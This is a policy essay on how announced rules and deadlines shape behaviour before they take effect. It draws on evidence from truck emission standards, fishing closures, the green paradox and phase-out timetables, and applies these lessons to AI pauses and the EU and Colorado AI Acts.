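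None of these measures would reassure a rival that was certain America would gain total superiority and abuse it. Real governments are less sure, so partial reassurance may be enough. Suppose a rival would attack only if it put the chance of being crushed above 10 per cent. It thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that AI can provide such superiority, a 50 per cent chance that America would get it, and a 60 per cent chance that America would then abuse it. Multiplied together, these give a 15 per cent chance of being crushed, so the rival attacks. If American measures lower the chance of abuse to 36 per cent, the overall chance falls to 9 per cent and the rival holds back. A rival that was certain AI could provide superiority and America would get it would still see a 36 per cent chance of being crushed, and would attack.

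## What people do between the announcement and the date

When a government announces a rule before it takes effect, people can use the time to prepare, or to do as much as possible of what the rule will forbid. Economists call both responses anticipation effects. After the Montreal Protocol of 1987, for example, a refrigerator maker could develop a model that worked without ozone-depleting chemicals, or stockpile the old coolant.

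People can rush to act before the date only if the activity can be done early. A haulage company can buy next year's truck this year, but a hospital can't perform next year's emergency operations. People gain most from rushing when the rule exempts whatever already exists on the date, an arrangement known as grandfathering. The length of the notice also matters, since a week may be too short to do anything and thirty years may be so long that nobody cares yet. People also respond only to the extent that they believe the rule will take effect.

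### Trucks bought before a new standard

In 2001 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set limits for diesel engines of model year 2007 and later that cut the permitted soot by 90 per cent and nitrogen oxides by slightly more. The limits covered only new engines, so a company that bought a truck with an older engine before they took effect could drive it until it wore out. The EPA expected the new technology to add $3,230 to the price of a large truck, while industry analysts and manufacturers expected $7,000 to $10,000.

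Suppose a truck costs $100,000, and each month of owning it before it is needed costs $1,000 in interest and ageing. A $10,000 surcharge then makes it worth buying the truck up to ten months early, while a $3,230 surcharge makes it worth buying only about three months early. Most of the rush should therefore come shortly before the date, however long ago the government announced the rule.

*Anticipation and environmental regulation* (Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins, 2018) compared monthly American sales of the heaviest trucks with the sales expected from economic growth, oil prices, the season and the year. It found 31,164 extra sales ahead of the standard, or about 4,450 a month for seven months, when an average month's sales were about 14,400. A slump of similar size followed, so buyers had mostly bought trucks earlier rather than bought more of them. The extra trucks would do up to $118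 million of environmental damage over their lifetimes. That is small compared with the expected benefits of the standard, which the EPA thought would prevent 8,300 deaths.

The size of the rush is less certain than the published figure suggests. In a 2017 version of the study, Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins tried different lengths for the period before and after the standard. Multiplying their monthly estimates by the number of months gives:

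| Months counted before the standard | Extra trucks a month | Extra trucks in total |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4,209 | about 17,000 |
| 5 | 2,248 | about 11,000 |
| 6 | 7,376 | about 44,000 |
| 7 | 4,480 | about 31,000 |
| 8 | 4,082 | about 33,000 |

Sources also disagree about when the standard began. The 2017 version gives July 2007, while Transport Topics' *Fleets Weigh Competing Technologies as New Emission Standards Loom* gives January. If January is right, the rule was already in force for six of the seven months before July. Dealers may still have been selling trucks with older engines in those months, but the sales figures don't show which engine a truck had.

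An earlier rule change provides separate evidence. The EPA had brought its 2004 diesel standards forward to October 2002. Lam and Bausell (2007), in *Strategic Behaviors Toward Environmental Regulation*, found that American and Canadian factories built 20 to 23 per cent more heavy trucks in the six months before that date than they otherwise would have. Price may not have been the only motive, because buyers who distrust a new product have reason to buy the old one early even if both cost the same. A purchasing manager at Schneider National, a large haulier, told Transport Topics that both rule changes had caused trouble with the engines' reliability as well as their cost.

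In 1982, the economist Howard Gruenspecht described another drawback of rules that apply only to new equipment. If new vehicles cost more, owners keep their older, dirtier ones longer. A rush to buy before the rules take effect partly offsets this, because a glut of new trucks lowers freight rates and makes the oldest trucks unprofitable sooner.

### Fishing before a closure

On 1 January 2015 the Pacific nation of Kiribati closed the Phoenix Islands Protected Area, which is about the size of California, to all commercial fishing. In *The blue paradox*, McDermott, Meng and colleagues (2019) used satellite tracking of boats to compare fishing there before the closure with fishing around Kiribati's two other island chains, where boats caught mostly the same kinds of tuna. Fishing followed almost the same trend in both places until September 2013, when people began searching online for news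 of a possible closure. It then rose in the Phoenix Islands and stayed level around the other islands.

McDermott and colleagues put the increase at 130 per cent. The ban would need a year and a half to prevent as much fishing as its announcement had added. After the closure, fishing in the reserve fell almost to zero.

The result surprised economists because nobody owned the fish. In a fishery open to everyone, boats should already be fishing until another hour at sea brings no profit, so they would gain nothing by fishing more before the date. But Kiribati limits access to its waters by selling it to foreign fleets, which may have left some profit to take.

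Without the comparison area, the same method can suggest a rush that didn't happen. After the United States announced a marine reserve off New England in 2016, tuna boats appeared in the area during the two months before it closed, though none had fished there at that time of year in 2014 or 2015. *Fishing activity before closure, during closure, and after reopening* reports that fishing increased just as much outside the boundary. The boats came because conditions were good that autumn.

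### The 1808 date

In an early and far graver example, the US Constitution barred Congress from banning the import of enslaved people before 1808, which gave slave traders twenty years' notice that a ban might come. South Carolina had closed its ports to the trade in 1787 but reopened them at the end of 1803. Charleston's customs records show about 5,400 enslaved people arriving in 1804 and about 15,700 in 1807. In March 1807 Congress passed a ban that took effect on the first day the Constitution allowed.

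Like the truck standard, the law gave people a reason to buy early. It freed no one already enslaved in the country and still allowed slaveholders to sell people between states, so a planter who expected to need more enslaved workers in 1810 could buy them in 1807.

It is hard to say how much of the increase the date caused. Cotton growing was spreading quickly, and the United States had bought Louisiana in 1803, so planters would probably have bought more enslaved people even without the ban. The rise between 1804 and 1807 fits a rush before the ban, but there is no similar port without an approaching ban to compare it with.

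### The green paradox

In 2008 the German economist Hans-Werner Sinn argued that climate policy might speed up the burning of fossil fuels, an effect he called the green paradox. If the owners of coal and oil expect governments to restrict their sales in future, they will sell more now. The extra supply lowers the price, and people burn more.

The argument is clearest for a fixed stock of oil, S₀, that costs nothing to extract. Its owners will spread their sales over time only if the price rises at the rate of interest, δ. If it rose more slowly, they would sell everything at once and invest the money. Suppose that a 1 per cent rise in price reduces demand by η per cent. Consumption after t years is then

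q(t) = δηS₀ × e^(−δηt)

*Empirical Tests of the Green Paradox for Climate Legislation* (Norman and Schlenker, 2024) illustrates this with an interest rate of 3 per cent and η of 0.59, so that people burn 1.77 per cent of the remaining oil each year. Suppose a law passed in 2010 caps consumption from 2050 at 17 per cent of its 2010 level, which it would otherwise not have reached until 2110. Oil owners would rather sell their oil cheaply before 2050 than be unable to sell it afterwards. With these numbers, the price falls by about 28 per cent as soon as the law passes, and consumption until 2050 is about 21 per cent higher than without the law, although people eventually burn all the oil in either case.

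Oil costs money to extract, and at a lower price some of it stays in the ground, so the effect should be smaller in practice. Its size also depends on whether buyers can respond to a lower price.

Di Maria, Lange and van der Werf (2014), in *Should we be worried about the green paradox?*, tested the theory on the Acid Rain Program, an American cap on power plants' sulphur dioxide emissions. The program became law in November 1990 and took effect for the dirtiest plants in January 1995. Mine owners therefore had four years to sell their coal, especially high-sulphur coal, before the cap made it harder to sell.

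In a 2012 version of the study, Di Maria and colleagues found that coal bought on the open market cost about 9 per cent less in 1990–92 than in 1987–89, and that the discount for dirty coal grew. But the plants facing the new cap burned no more coal than similar plants that the first phase didn't cover. Most plants bought under long contracts, so they couldn't take advantage of the lower price. Among the plants that bought more than 40 per cent of their coal on the open market, coal use rose by roughly 14 to 17 per cent relative to other plants facing the cap.

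The plants didn't switch to dirtier coal either, although it had become relatively cheaper. They moved to cleaner coal before they had to, as the programme's designers would have wanted. The mine owners' response is therefore consistent with a rush to sell before the date, while the plants prepared for it. The evidence on quantities is stronger than the evidence on price, because the price comparison has no control group. Di Maria and colleagues allow for transport costs, mining productivity and the price of gas, but something else could have made coal cheaper after 1990.

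### Reacting to a law that never passed

To study belief directly, a researcher needs a measure of how likely people thought a rule was. Norman and Schlenker had one for the Waxman-Markey bill, which would have capped American greenhouse gas emissions. In 2009 and 2010, people traded prediction-market contracts that paid out if a bill of this kind passed, so the price showed how likely traders thought that was.

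When the bill's chances rose, the price of oil for future delivery fell, and it fell most for the latest delivery dates. Companies also held less oil in storage. The effect was larger on days when the bill's chances changed sharply, usually because of committee meetings that Congress had scheduled well in advance. Falling oil prices are therefore unlikely to have caused the rise in the bill's chances.

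Norman and Schlenker estimate that passing the bill would have immediately raised world oil consumption by 2 per cent. The debate alone raised consumption by 8 million tonnes, about a day's world use. Congress never passed the bill, so the later cuts never happened.

In *Green Expectations*, Lemoine (2017) found a similar effect for coal. Coal futures rose when the Senate's attempt at a climate law collapsed in April 2010, and he estimates that the attempt may have added over 12 million tons of carbon dioxide by then. His study depends on a single event, and the Deepwater Horizon oil spill happened in the same week. Norman and Schlenker use many daily changes, so such a coincidence is less likely to distort their result.

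A government can't avoid a rush before a rule takes effect by keeping its plans uncertain, because a rule that people only half expect can still cause some of that rush. If the rule never comes, the rush is its only effect.

### Preparing early, or not reacting at all

The Montreal Protocol provides some of the best evidence that an announced phase-out can make people prepare. Eugenie Dugoua's *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* uses patents and scientific articles to show that research on substitutes for the restricted chemicals increased sharply after the treaty was signed in 1987, compared with research on other industrial pollutants. The original timetable gave companies about a decade to halve production, and a company with a good substitute could expect to sell it to all the others.

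Businesses can also prepare by investing less in whatever a rule will restrict. Bogmans, Pescatori and Prifti (2023), in *The Impact of Climate Policy on Oil and Gas Investment*, used companies' own documents to measure each company's exposure to climate policy. They conclude that such policies reduced listed oil and gas companies' investment by 6.5 per cent between 2015 and 2019, with the largest effect in Europe. This is weaker evidence about announced dates, because the measure covers climate policy in general.

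An oil company that expects a cap could drill fewer new wells and still pump its existing ones faster. A new well that takes years to pay for itself is a poor investment if a cap is coming, but the company still has reason to empty the wells it already has. The result that Bogmans and colleagues report may therefore be compatible with the green paradox, although they present it as a contradiction.

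Farmers in California seem to have done neither. A 2014 law requires local agencies to stop groundwater depletion by 2040 or, in some areas, 2042. In *Anticipatory Effects of Regulating the Commons*, Bruno and Hagerty (2025) compared farmland on either side of the boundaries between neighbouring agencies, where the soil and water levels are similar but one side must eventually cut its pumping more. There were 73 pairs of neighbouring agencies, according to the University of California's agricultural division (UC ANR).

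Farmers facing larger cuts did not pump measurably more water while they could, or plant measurably fewer orchards, which need water for decades. They also drilled about as many new wells as their neighbours. Since both investment and water use stayed the same, Bruno and Hagerty reject the idea that extra pumping and reduced planting cancelled each other out. They think farmers either expect much weaker limits than the law implies or care little about losses so far ahead.

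The distance of the date could be enough to explain why farmers delay adjusting. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, a loss of $100 in 26 years counts for about $8 today, and at 15 per cent for less than $3. Long notice is meant to let people adjust gradually, but a farmer who discounts this heavily will start only when the date is near. A government that wants earlier preparation could set smaller limits that take effect sooner.

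### Agreements at the last minute

People who have to agree on something by a set date often wait until just before it. In *The Deadline Effect in Bargaining* (1988), Alvin Roth, Keith Murnighan and Françoise Schoumaker reviewed four experiments in which pairs of strangers had a few minutes to divide a set of lottery tickets. If they failed to agree in time, neither got anything. A large share of the agreements came in the last 30 seconds, many of them in the last five. When the experimenters changed the prizes or what the players knew, the terms of the deals changed much more than their timing.

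Waiting makes sense for each player. Someone who gives way early loses whatever the other might have conceded later, and delay carries no penalty until time runs out. But if both wait for the final seconds, they may miss the deadline by accident even though both wanted a deal. Waiting can also serve people who don't want an agreement at all, as when insurgents hold back until an announced troop withdrawal.

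A leading AI developer might offer to pause for four months and continue the pause only if named rivals join. The rivals would have little reason to answer in the first three months. If the developer then extended the deadline because talks were going well, the rivals would learn that its deadlines could move. The developer could avoid this by requiring rivals to take small steps earlier, such as admitting inspectors in the second month.

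Deadlines also help people who put off unpleasant work. In *Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance* (2002), Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch let one class of professionals at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology choose binding deadlines for three papers. Most chose dates before the end of the course, although this gave them less time and no formal advantage. Another class, which had to meet evenly spaced deadlines, got better marks. In a second experiment, people proofreading three texts found the most errors when they had evenly spaced deadlines and the fewest when everything was due at the end.

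In *Present-bias, Procrastination and Deadlines in a Field Experiment* (2020), Alberto Bisin and Kyle Hyndman found less benefit from deadlines. Their students also wanted to set themselves deadlines, but the deadlines didn't make the students more likely to finish their tasks.

These experiments are weak evidence of how a company will behave. A student who delays an essay is usually struggling with their own habits, whereas a company may delay safeguards because its managers have decided to spend the money elsewhere. Companies also have budgets, project managers and competitors. The rush of safety frameworks just before the Paris summit in February 2025 resembles the students' behaviour, but the companies may have seen no advantage in publishing sooner.

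### Stockpiling before an AI pause

Before a pause, a company can move computing time from customers to development, though it can't use the next year's computing time early. It can also store what it produces. Developers increasingly train models on text and solved problems that other models have generated, and this data stays usable until the pause is over.

Companies might generate training data before a pause begins and use it when the pause ends. The AI Futures Project sees this as one of the biggest weaknesses of its proposed temporary pause, under which companies would spend all their compute on serving customers. It doesn't estimate how much data they could store, but the amount would depend partly on how much notice they had. Suppose a company normally spends 20 per cent of its compute on generating data and learns of a six-month pause three months ahead. If it raises that share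 to 60 per cent until the pause begins, it will store as much extra data as it would normally have generated during the whole pause. With one month's notice, it could store only two months' worth.

The stored data wouldn't replace the training runs and experiments the company missed, and some of it might be out of date by the end of the pause. Customers would also notice if a company took so much compute away from them. Still, the pause would delay progress by less than six months.

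Companies could also get around the restriction during the pause, for example by paying an outside firm to generate data with their models. The AI Futures Project would therefore bar them from buying AI-generated data or training on records of customers' use. Neither rule would stop companies from stockpiling data before the pause. A ban on using data generated after the announcement might, but inspectors would have to determine when a company had produced each batch.

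Other limits would encourage different kinds of haste. If companies must wait nine months after training a model before using it for AI research, they have a reason to finish training early so that the wait begins sooner. If a future agreement will divide compute according to past use, they have a reason to use more before it begins. *Grandfathering with Anticipation* (Costello and Grainger, 2022) studies this second problem for natural resources and finds that "reverse grandfathering", which favours those who used less in the past, leaves larger stocks and makes society better off than either traditional grandfathering or an auction. For AI, such a rule would penalise the largest developers, whose consent an agreement needs most.

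### Extra time for existing AI models

The European Union's AI Act gave developers a reason to release general-purpose models before 2 August 2025. Its duties for these models, which include documenting the model and summarising its training data, began to apply on that date, but developers of models already on the European market have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The law came into force a year before these duties began, so companies had plenty of notice.

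The two extra years were worth less than they seem. The European Commission couldn't fine any developer under these rules until August 2026, so releasing a model early added only one year without the risk of a fine. A truck bought before the engine standard may run for decades, but a leading AI model is usually surpassed within months, so few customers will want a July 2025 model by August 2027.

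OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days after the cut-off. If the company had valued the extra time highly, it could probably have released the model a week sooner, at least in Europe. One release doesn't show how other companies behaved. To measure the effect on release dates, a researcher would need each company's original release plans, which companies rarely publish.

A developer can get more from the exemption by continuing to improve an old model. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 generally treat everything a developer builds on one large pre-training run as the same model. A developer could therefore make a model much more capable through later training and still have until 2027 to comply.

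The Act's exemption for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, could cause a stronger rush. A system already on the market when those rules begin has to comply only if its design later changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must eventually comply regardless. A company could sell a system just before the date and avoid the rules for as long as it doesn't change the design significantly. It would then have a reason not to fix a serious flaw, much as truck owners had a reason to keep their old engines.

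Lawmakers can weaken these incentives by exempting only what existed when they announced the rule. A haulage company would then gain nothing by rushing to buy trucks after the announcement. But lawmakers have to set the cut-off before news of the rule gets out, and people who ordered equipment in good faith may find it unfair. Lawmakers can also let the exemption expire after a short time, as the AI Act does for general-purpose models.

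Governments also need the interval to prepare. The AI Futures Project wants the American government to try out the proposed limits before it needs them, starting with a requirement that companies spend 5 to 20 per cent of their compute on safety research. It also wants officials to choose and vet auditors in advance and agree with companies on what the auditors may see.

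## Timetables in law that were kept, moved or dropped

When governments have not prepared for a deadline, the easiest remedy is to move it. The European Union did this in July 2026, six days before the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems were due to apply. Older timetables for chemicals, power stations and cars have had more time to succeed or fail. They differ in what the government promised, how much notice it gave, whether a substitute existed, and who could change the date.

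### The Montreal Protocol

In September 1987 two dozen countries agreed to limit chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, foams and spray cans and which damage the ozone layer. They then tightened the timetable twice before the last of the original cuts was due:

| Decision | Cuts in CFCs for industrial countries, compared with 1986 |
|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | 20% from mid-1993, 50% from mid-1998 |
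| London, 1990 | 50% from 1995, 85% from 1997, 100% from 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | 75% from 1994, 100% from 1996 |

The treaty made this easy by separating adjustments from amendments. Adding a chemical takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. Changing the steps for a chemical already covered takes only an adjustment, which binds every member about six months after formal notice. If members can't reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can adopt an adjustment, and since 1990 that majority must include most of the developing countries voting and most of the industrial ones. Panels of scientists and engineers report at least every four years on the ozone layer and the available substitutes, so members have recent evidence when they vote.

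In 1987, most uses of CFCs had no substitute on the market. DuPont, the largest producer, had said in 1986 that it could develop some in about five years if regulation created a market for them. The companies with the most to lose from the ban could therefore also profit from it by selling substitutes.

Industrial countries stopped nearly all CFC production on time. Most exceptions were for uses such as asthma inhalers, and a country had to apply for them and show that no feasible alternative existed. Developing countries had until 2010 and received money from a special fund. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one CFC had been rising since about 2012, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions fell again after the discovery.

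The same treaty's phase-out of methyl bromide, a gas farmers used to kill soil pests, went less smoothly. Industrial countries were supposed to stop using it in 2005, but American strawberry and tomato growers had no alternative they considered good enough. The other members let the United States use more than a third of its 1991 amount that year, and exemptions continued for another decade. Since the procedure was much the same for both chemicals, the difference probably came from how good the substitutes were.

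### Britain's coal power stations

In November 2015 Amber Rudd, the energy secretary, proposed closing Britain's coal power stations by 2025, provided new gas power stations could replace them in time. This was a statement of policy, so a later minister could have abandoned it without asking Parliament to repeal a law. In 2021 the government instead brought the deadline forward to 1 October 2024. The last station, Ratcliffe-on-Soar, closed on 30 September 2024.

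By then there was little coal power left to close. Coal had produced about 40 per cent of Britain's electricity in 2012 and just over a fifth in 2015, but less than 2 per cent in 2020. A major cause was a tax on power stations' carbon emissions, which reached £18 a tonne in 2015. A coal station emits roughly 0.9 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour and a modern gas station about 0.37, so the tax added about £16 per megawatt-hour to the cost of coal power and £7 to the cost of gas power. European pollution rules had already closed some of the older stations, and wind power was growing quickly.

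The date may have discouraged owners from spending money to keep their stations running, but coal would have declined steeply without it. The date came closest to being tested in the winter of 2022–23, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made gas scarce. The government paid owners to keep several coal units on standby beyond their planned closure, but did not change the national date.

### California's electric cars

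In September 1990 California's Air Resources Board ordered the seven largest carmakers to make 2 per cent of the new cars they offered in the state emission-free from 1998, rising to 5 per cent in 2001 and 10 per cent in 2003. General Motors had shown a prototype electric car that January, but its lead-acid batteries were heavy and gave it a short range.

The board had to review the rule every two years. In 1995 a panel of battery experts told the board that better batteries would not be on the market by 1998. The following March the board dropped all the requirements for years before 2003, and in return the carmakers agreed to put a limited number of electric cars on the road and to sell cleaner petrol cars nationwide. Later revisions let carmakers meet part of the 2003 requirement with hybrids and very clean petrol cars. General Motors and DaimlerChrysler sued, and in 2002 a federal judge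 blocked the rule for two model years. Electric cars did not reach 10 per cent of new sales in California until around 2021.

Carmakers may have expected the government to give way once the date was near, like the people who built on the flood plain in Kydland and Prescott's example. But the experts may have been right about the batteries. Outsiders could not easily tell which explanation was correct, because carmakers paid for much of the battery research and knew most about its progress.

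The rule still kept some engineers working on electric cars in the 1990s, and its later system of tradable credits became an important source of income for Tesla. In 2022 the board set a new date, 2035, for ending sales of new petrol-only cars. In June 2025 Congress and President Trump revoked the federal permission that California needed, and the state went to court.

### Germany's nuclear plants

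Germany moved the end date for its nuclear power later, then earlier, then slightly later again. A 2002 law, which followed an agreement with the power companies, limited how much more electricity each plant could produce. At their usual output, the last plants would have closed in about 2021 or 2022. In late 2010, a new government extended the plants' lives by an average of 12 years. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, the same government closed eight plants at once and set closing dates for the others, the last in December 2022. During the gas shortage, parliament let the last three plants run three and a half months longer, until 15 April 2023.

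An ordinary parliamentary majority could make each of these changes, but the 2011 reversal was expensive. In 2016 the Constitutional Court held that the companies deserved compensation for money they had invested relying on the extension, and for production rights they could no longer use. In 2021 the government agreed to pay them about €2.4 billion.

Germany phased out nuclear power close to its original schedule, but that doesn't make the schedule a good one, because the available substitute was worse for public health. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha found that fossil fuels replaced much of the lost nuclear power, and that most of the cost to society came from deaths caused by air pollution.

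### The 2035 car rule

The EU set a deadline for ending exhaust emissions from new cars when electric models were already on sale. Its parliament approved the rule in February 2023 by 340 votes to 279, according to the European Parliament's *Fit for 55*. New cars must have zero exhaust emissions from 2035, which in practice rules out petrol and diesel. Several carmakers, including Volvo and Volkswagen, already planned to stop selling combustion cars in Europe by then, according to Engadget's *European Parliament votes to ban new gas car sales by 2035*.

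The first concession came in May 2025 and concerned a nearer target. Carmakers may now average their emissions over 2025, 2026 and 2027 instead of meeting the limit each year, so a bad first year no longer means a fine if they make up for it. In December the European Commission proposed to lower the 2035 target itself, and others have since gone further:

| Position | Cut in exhaust emissions by 2035 | What happens to the rest |
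|---|---|---|
| Law in force | 100% | Nothing remains |
| Commission, December 2025 | 90% | Carmakers offset all of it with credits for low-carbon steel or renewable fuels |
| German and French leaders, October 2026 | 90% | Carmakers need not offset it |
| Parliament's environment committee, November 2026 | 87.5% | Steel credits cover up to 7.5 points, for a total of 95% |

The details of the October deal come from *EU couvá od zákazu spalovacích motorů*, in the Czech newsletter Dekarbo update. In late November, Ireland prepared a draft for the member states that kept the 90 per cent cut and put off the hardest political questions, according to Il Messaggero's *Auto Ue*. The committee's text is only a negotiating position, and the full parliament was due to vote on it in December. The 100 per cent target stays in force until both institutions adopt a new law, as noted in Motor1's *EU Softens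 2035 Combustion Engine Ban, Giving Carmakers More Breathing Room* (2026).

A cut of 87.5 per cent leaves an eighth of the 2021 emissions. One new car in eight could still have a combustion engine if those cars emitted as much as the average new car did in 2021, or one in four if they were hybrids that emitted half as much. The committee would also count cars that run only on approved renewable or low-carbon fuels as emission-free, which would allow more combustion cars.

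Euronews' *MEPs back further weakening of 2035 car emissions targets* (2026) attributes the reversal to heavy pressure from the car industry and national governments. Electric cars were available but made up only about a fifth of new sales in the EU. The Greens object that moving the targets undermines investment. A carmaker that spent billions to be ready for 2035 would compete with one that spent less and lobbied for a later or softer rule.

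### Famous cases and a success rate

These cases don't show how often governments keep their dates. Suppose governments keep 70 of 100 timetables, and a tenth of the kept ones become well known but half of the abandoned ones do. The well-known cases would then be 7 successes and 15 failures, and a reader who counted only those would infer a success rate of 32 per cent. If successes were more likely than failures to become well known, the reader's estimate would be too high instead.

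A single case can be misleading even within one field, as plans to phase out nuclear power show. Germany closed its nuclear plants. Sweden's parliament decided after a 1980 referendum to close all of the country's reactors by 2010, but six still run. Belgium set 2025 as the end date in a 2003 law and repealed it in May 2025.

Nobody seems to have counted how often governments keep legislated phase-out dates, but there are counts for related promises. Xiaoyan Jiang, Shawn Kim and Shirley Lu (2025) examined 1,041 companies that had promised to cut their emissions by 2020. Of these, 88 had failed and another 320 had stopped reporting on the target. About 61 per cent are therefore known to have succeeded, or 88 per cent of those that kept reporting. The failures drew no clear reaction from investors or the press. The companies had set these targets voluntarily, so the targets were probably easier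 to meet than a legal phase-out.

Officials are worse at meeting the dates a legislature sets for writing rules. The Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking reform of 2010, set hundreds of such dates. By its third anniversary, agencies had missed more than 60 per cent of those that had passed, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Such delays matter for a phase-out or a safety law when companies need the rules before they can comply.

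### The EU AI Act's high-risk rules

This happened with the EU AI Act, which came into force on 1 August 2024. Its strictest duties for AI systems, as distinct from general-purpose models, apply to systems it classes as high-risk. These are either stand-alone systems for purposes such as hiring, credit, education and policing, or AI built into products that already have safety laws, such as lifts and toys. A provider has to manage risks, use suitable data, allow for human oversight and show that the system complies before selling it.

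The Act describes these duties broadly and leaves the details to technical standards. A company that follows an official standard is presumed to comply. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to deliver the standards by April 2025, but they were late. Many member states also failed to name the authorities meant to supervise the rules, and the Commission missed its own February 2026 deadline for guidance on which systems count as high-risk.

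In November 2025 the Commission proposed to link the start of the rules to the readiness of the standards and other guidance. Once it had confirmed that they were available, companies would have had six or twelve months to comply. A final date would have applied if the confirmation never came. The law that the EU adopted in July 2026 kept only the final dates:

| | Stand-alone systems | AI built into regulated products |
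|---|---|---|
| Act of 2024 | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Proposal of November 2025 | Six months after the Commission's confirmation, and by 2 December 2027 at the latest | Twelve months after the confirmation, and by 2 August 2028 at the latest |
| Law of July 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) justify the delay on the grounds that late standards and missing authorities had made compliance more expensive than lawmakers expected and would have made the rules harder to apply. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, denied that the EU was backing down and wanted the standards and guidance to be ready first, according to TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*. Joerg Heidrich, a German IT lawyer quoted in The Decoder's *Europe's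 answer to AI regulation complexity is to just delay most of it*, thought the original date was practically impossible to meet.

Civil rights groups objected that people would go another 16 months without protection from faulty hiring or credit software. The legal scholar Raposo (2026) considers the rules themselves excessive and complains in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the EU "only bought (itself) more time" instead of improving them. Both objections have some merit. A delay is useful if the standards are finished during it, but the EU had already given the standards bodies more than two years.

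Under the proposal, the stand-alone rules would have begun six months after the Commission confirmed that the standards were ready, or on a fixed backstop date, whichever came first. If the standards had been ready in December 2026, the rules would have begun in June 2027, six months earlier than they now will. Lawmakers gave up that possibility to make the date certain. Under the proposal, companies might have had only six months' notice, and the Commission would have decided when it began. Industry would also have had some influence over the date, because companies supply many of the experts who write European standards, though the backstop would have limited how much they could gain by working slowly.

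If the standards are late again, a fixed date will mean the EU has to either enforce rules that companies struggle to interpret or pass another postponement. The regulation directs the Commission to have everything in place "in due time" but sets no penalty if it doesn't.

The way the EU changed the date caused problems of its own. From November 2025, companies had to guess whether the August 2026 deadline would still apply. Pala (2026) reports in *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations* that negotiators reached a deal in May and national governments gave final approval on 29 June. The law postponing the deadline took effect on 27 July. Companies that had bet on a delay had saved money that those preparing on time had already spent.

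The postponement also gave companies more time (16 months for stand-alone systems) to use the exemption for systems already on the market when the rules begin. Under the regulation, selling one unit before then is enough to exempt later units of the same type and model if the design stays unchanged. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must still comply by August 2030.

Most of the Act's other dates did not change. The duties for general-purpose models continue on their original timetable, and most transparency duties began in August 2026, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) explains. The Omnibus also banned, from 2 December 2026, AI systems that produce child abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. These bans, unlike the rules for high-risk systems, did not depend on technical standards being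 ready.

### Colorado's AI Act

Colorado moved the start date of its AI law and then replaced the law. In May 2024 it became the first US state to pass a comprehensive AI statute. Companies whose systems helped decide who got a job, a loan or a home would have had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, assess each system's impact every year and report any discrimination they found to the attorney general.

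Colorado's AI Act was originally due to take effect on 1 February 2026. AI companies and Governor Jared Polis, who had signed the law, soon warned that it went too far, according to Mondaq's *What To Know About Colorado's Repeal And Replacement Of Its Landmark AI Act*. Legislators tried to amend it in 2025, failed to agree and postponed it to 30 June 2026. On 14 May 2026, Polis signed a bill that repealed the act before it took effect and replaced it with a law that applies from 1 January 2027.

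Colorado's new law, SB 26-189, drops the earlier law's duty of care, yearly assessments and self-reporting. Companies must instead tell people when an automated system will influence an important decision about them. After a refusal, they must explain the system's role within 30 days, let the person correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, offer a human review. According to National Law Review's *Colorado's SB 26-189* (2026), each violation can cost up to $20,000, and only the attorney general can enforce the law.

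Companies must comply by January 2027, but the attorney general has agreed in a federal lawsuit not to start enforcement for a period set by the court. In October he was still collecting comments on the rules that will define several of the duties, according to Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026).

Robert Rodriguez, the state senator who sponsored both laws, told CBS News that he had perhaps been "a little bit ahead" of his time (*Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*, 2026). The narrower law may well be better, but it removed a legal defence that companies would have had under the old one if they followed a recognised risk-management framework and found and fixed their own violations. Companies that built such programmes early therefore lost part of what they had paid for, and have less reason to start early next time.

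The two AI laws suggest that postponing a law puts its content at greater risk when its supporters already disagree about that content. The EU softened some duties, including the one to train staff, but kept the core of its rules for high-risk systems. In Colorado, each delay gave the law's opponents another legislative session to rewrite it.

### Writing flexibility in advance

Both legislatures changed their dates by passing new laws under time pressure. The original laws could have included terms for changing the dates, such as an escape clause for emergencies. Economists have studied how large the penalty for using such a clause should be.

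Susanne Lohmann's *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992) considers a government that appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does. The government can overrule the banker, but doing so brings it a fixed loss. Suppose the loss is 3. In ordinary times overruling would gain the government 1, so it leaves the banker alone. In a deep recession it would gain 5. Anticipating this, the banker loosens policy just enough to bring the gain down to 3, and the government has no reason to step in. In the model, the best loss is above zero but not so high that the government could never act. The banker then keeps inflation low in most years and loosens policy in a crisis.

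Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner applied similar reasoning to trade in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (2001). Governments sign trade agreements without knowing which industries will later demand protection. An escape clause lets them raise a tariff for a while without leaving the agreement, but they must accept a penalty, such as compensating their trading partners. Suppose a government loses 2 by keeping to the agreement in an ordinary year and 10 in a crisis, and would lose 8 by leaving for good. If the penalty for using the clause is 5, the government uses it only in a crisis. If the penalty is 1, the government uses the clause every year, and if the penalty is 9, it leaves the agreement when a crisis comes.

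A deployment limit for AI could use the same principle. A developer that needed more time could pay for an extension at a price that rises each month, or a legislature could require a two-thirds vote to postpone a deadline. The price would be hard to set because nobody knows how much a delay will be worth. A fee that would ruin a small company would be a minor expense for a developer with $70 billion in yearly revenue, so a share of revenue would work better than a fixed sum.

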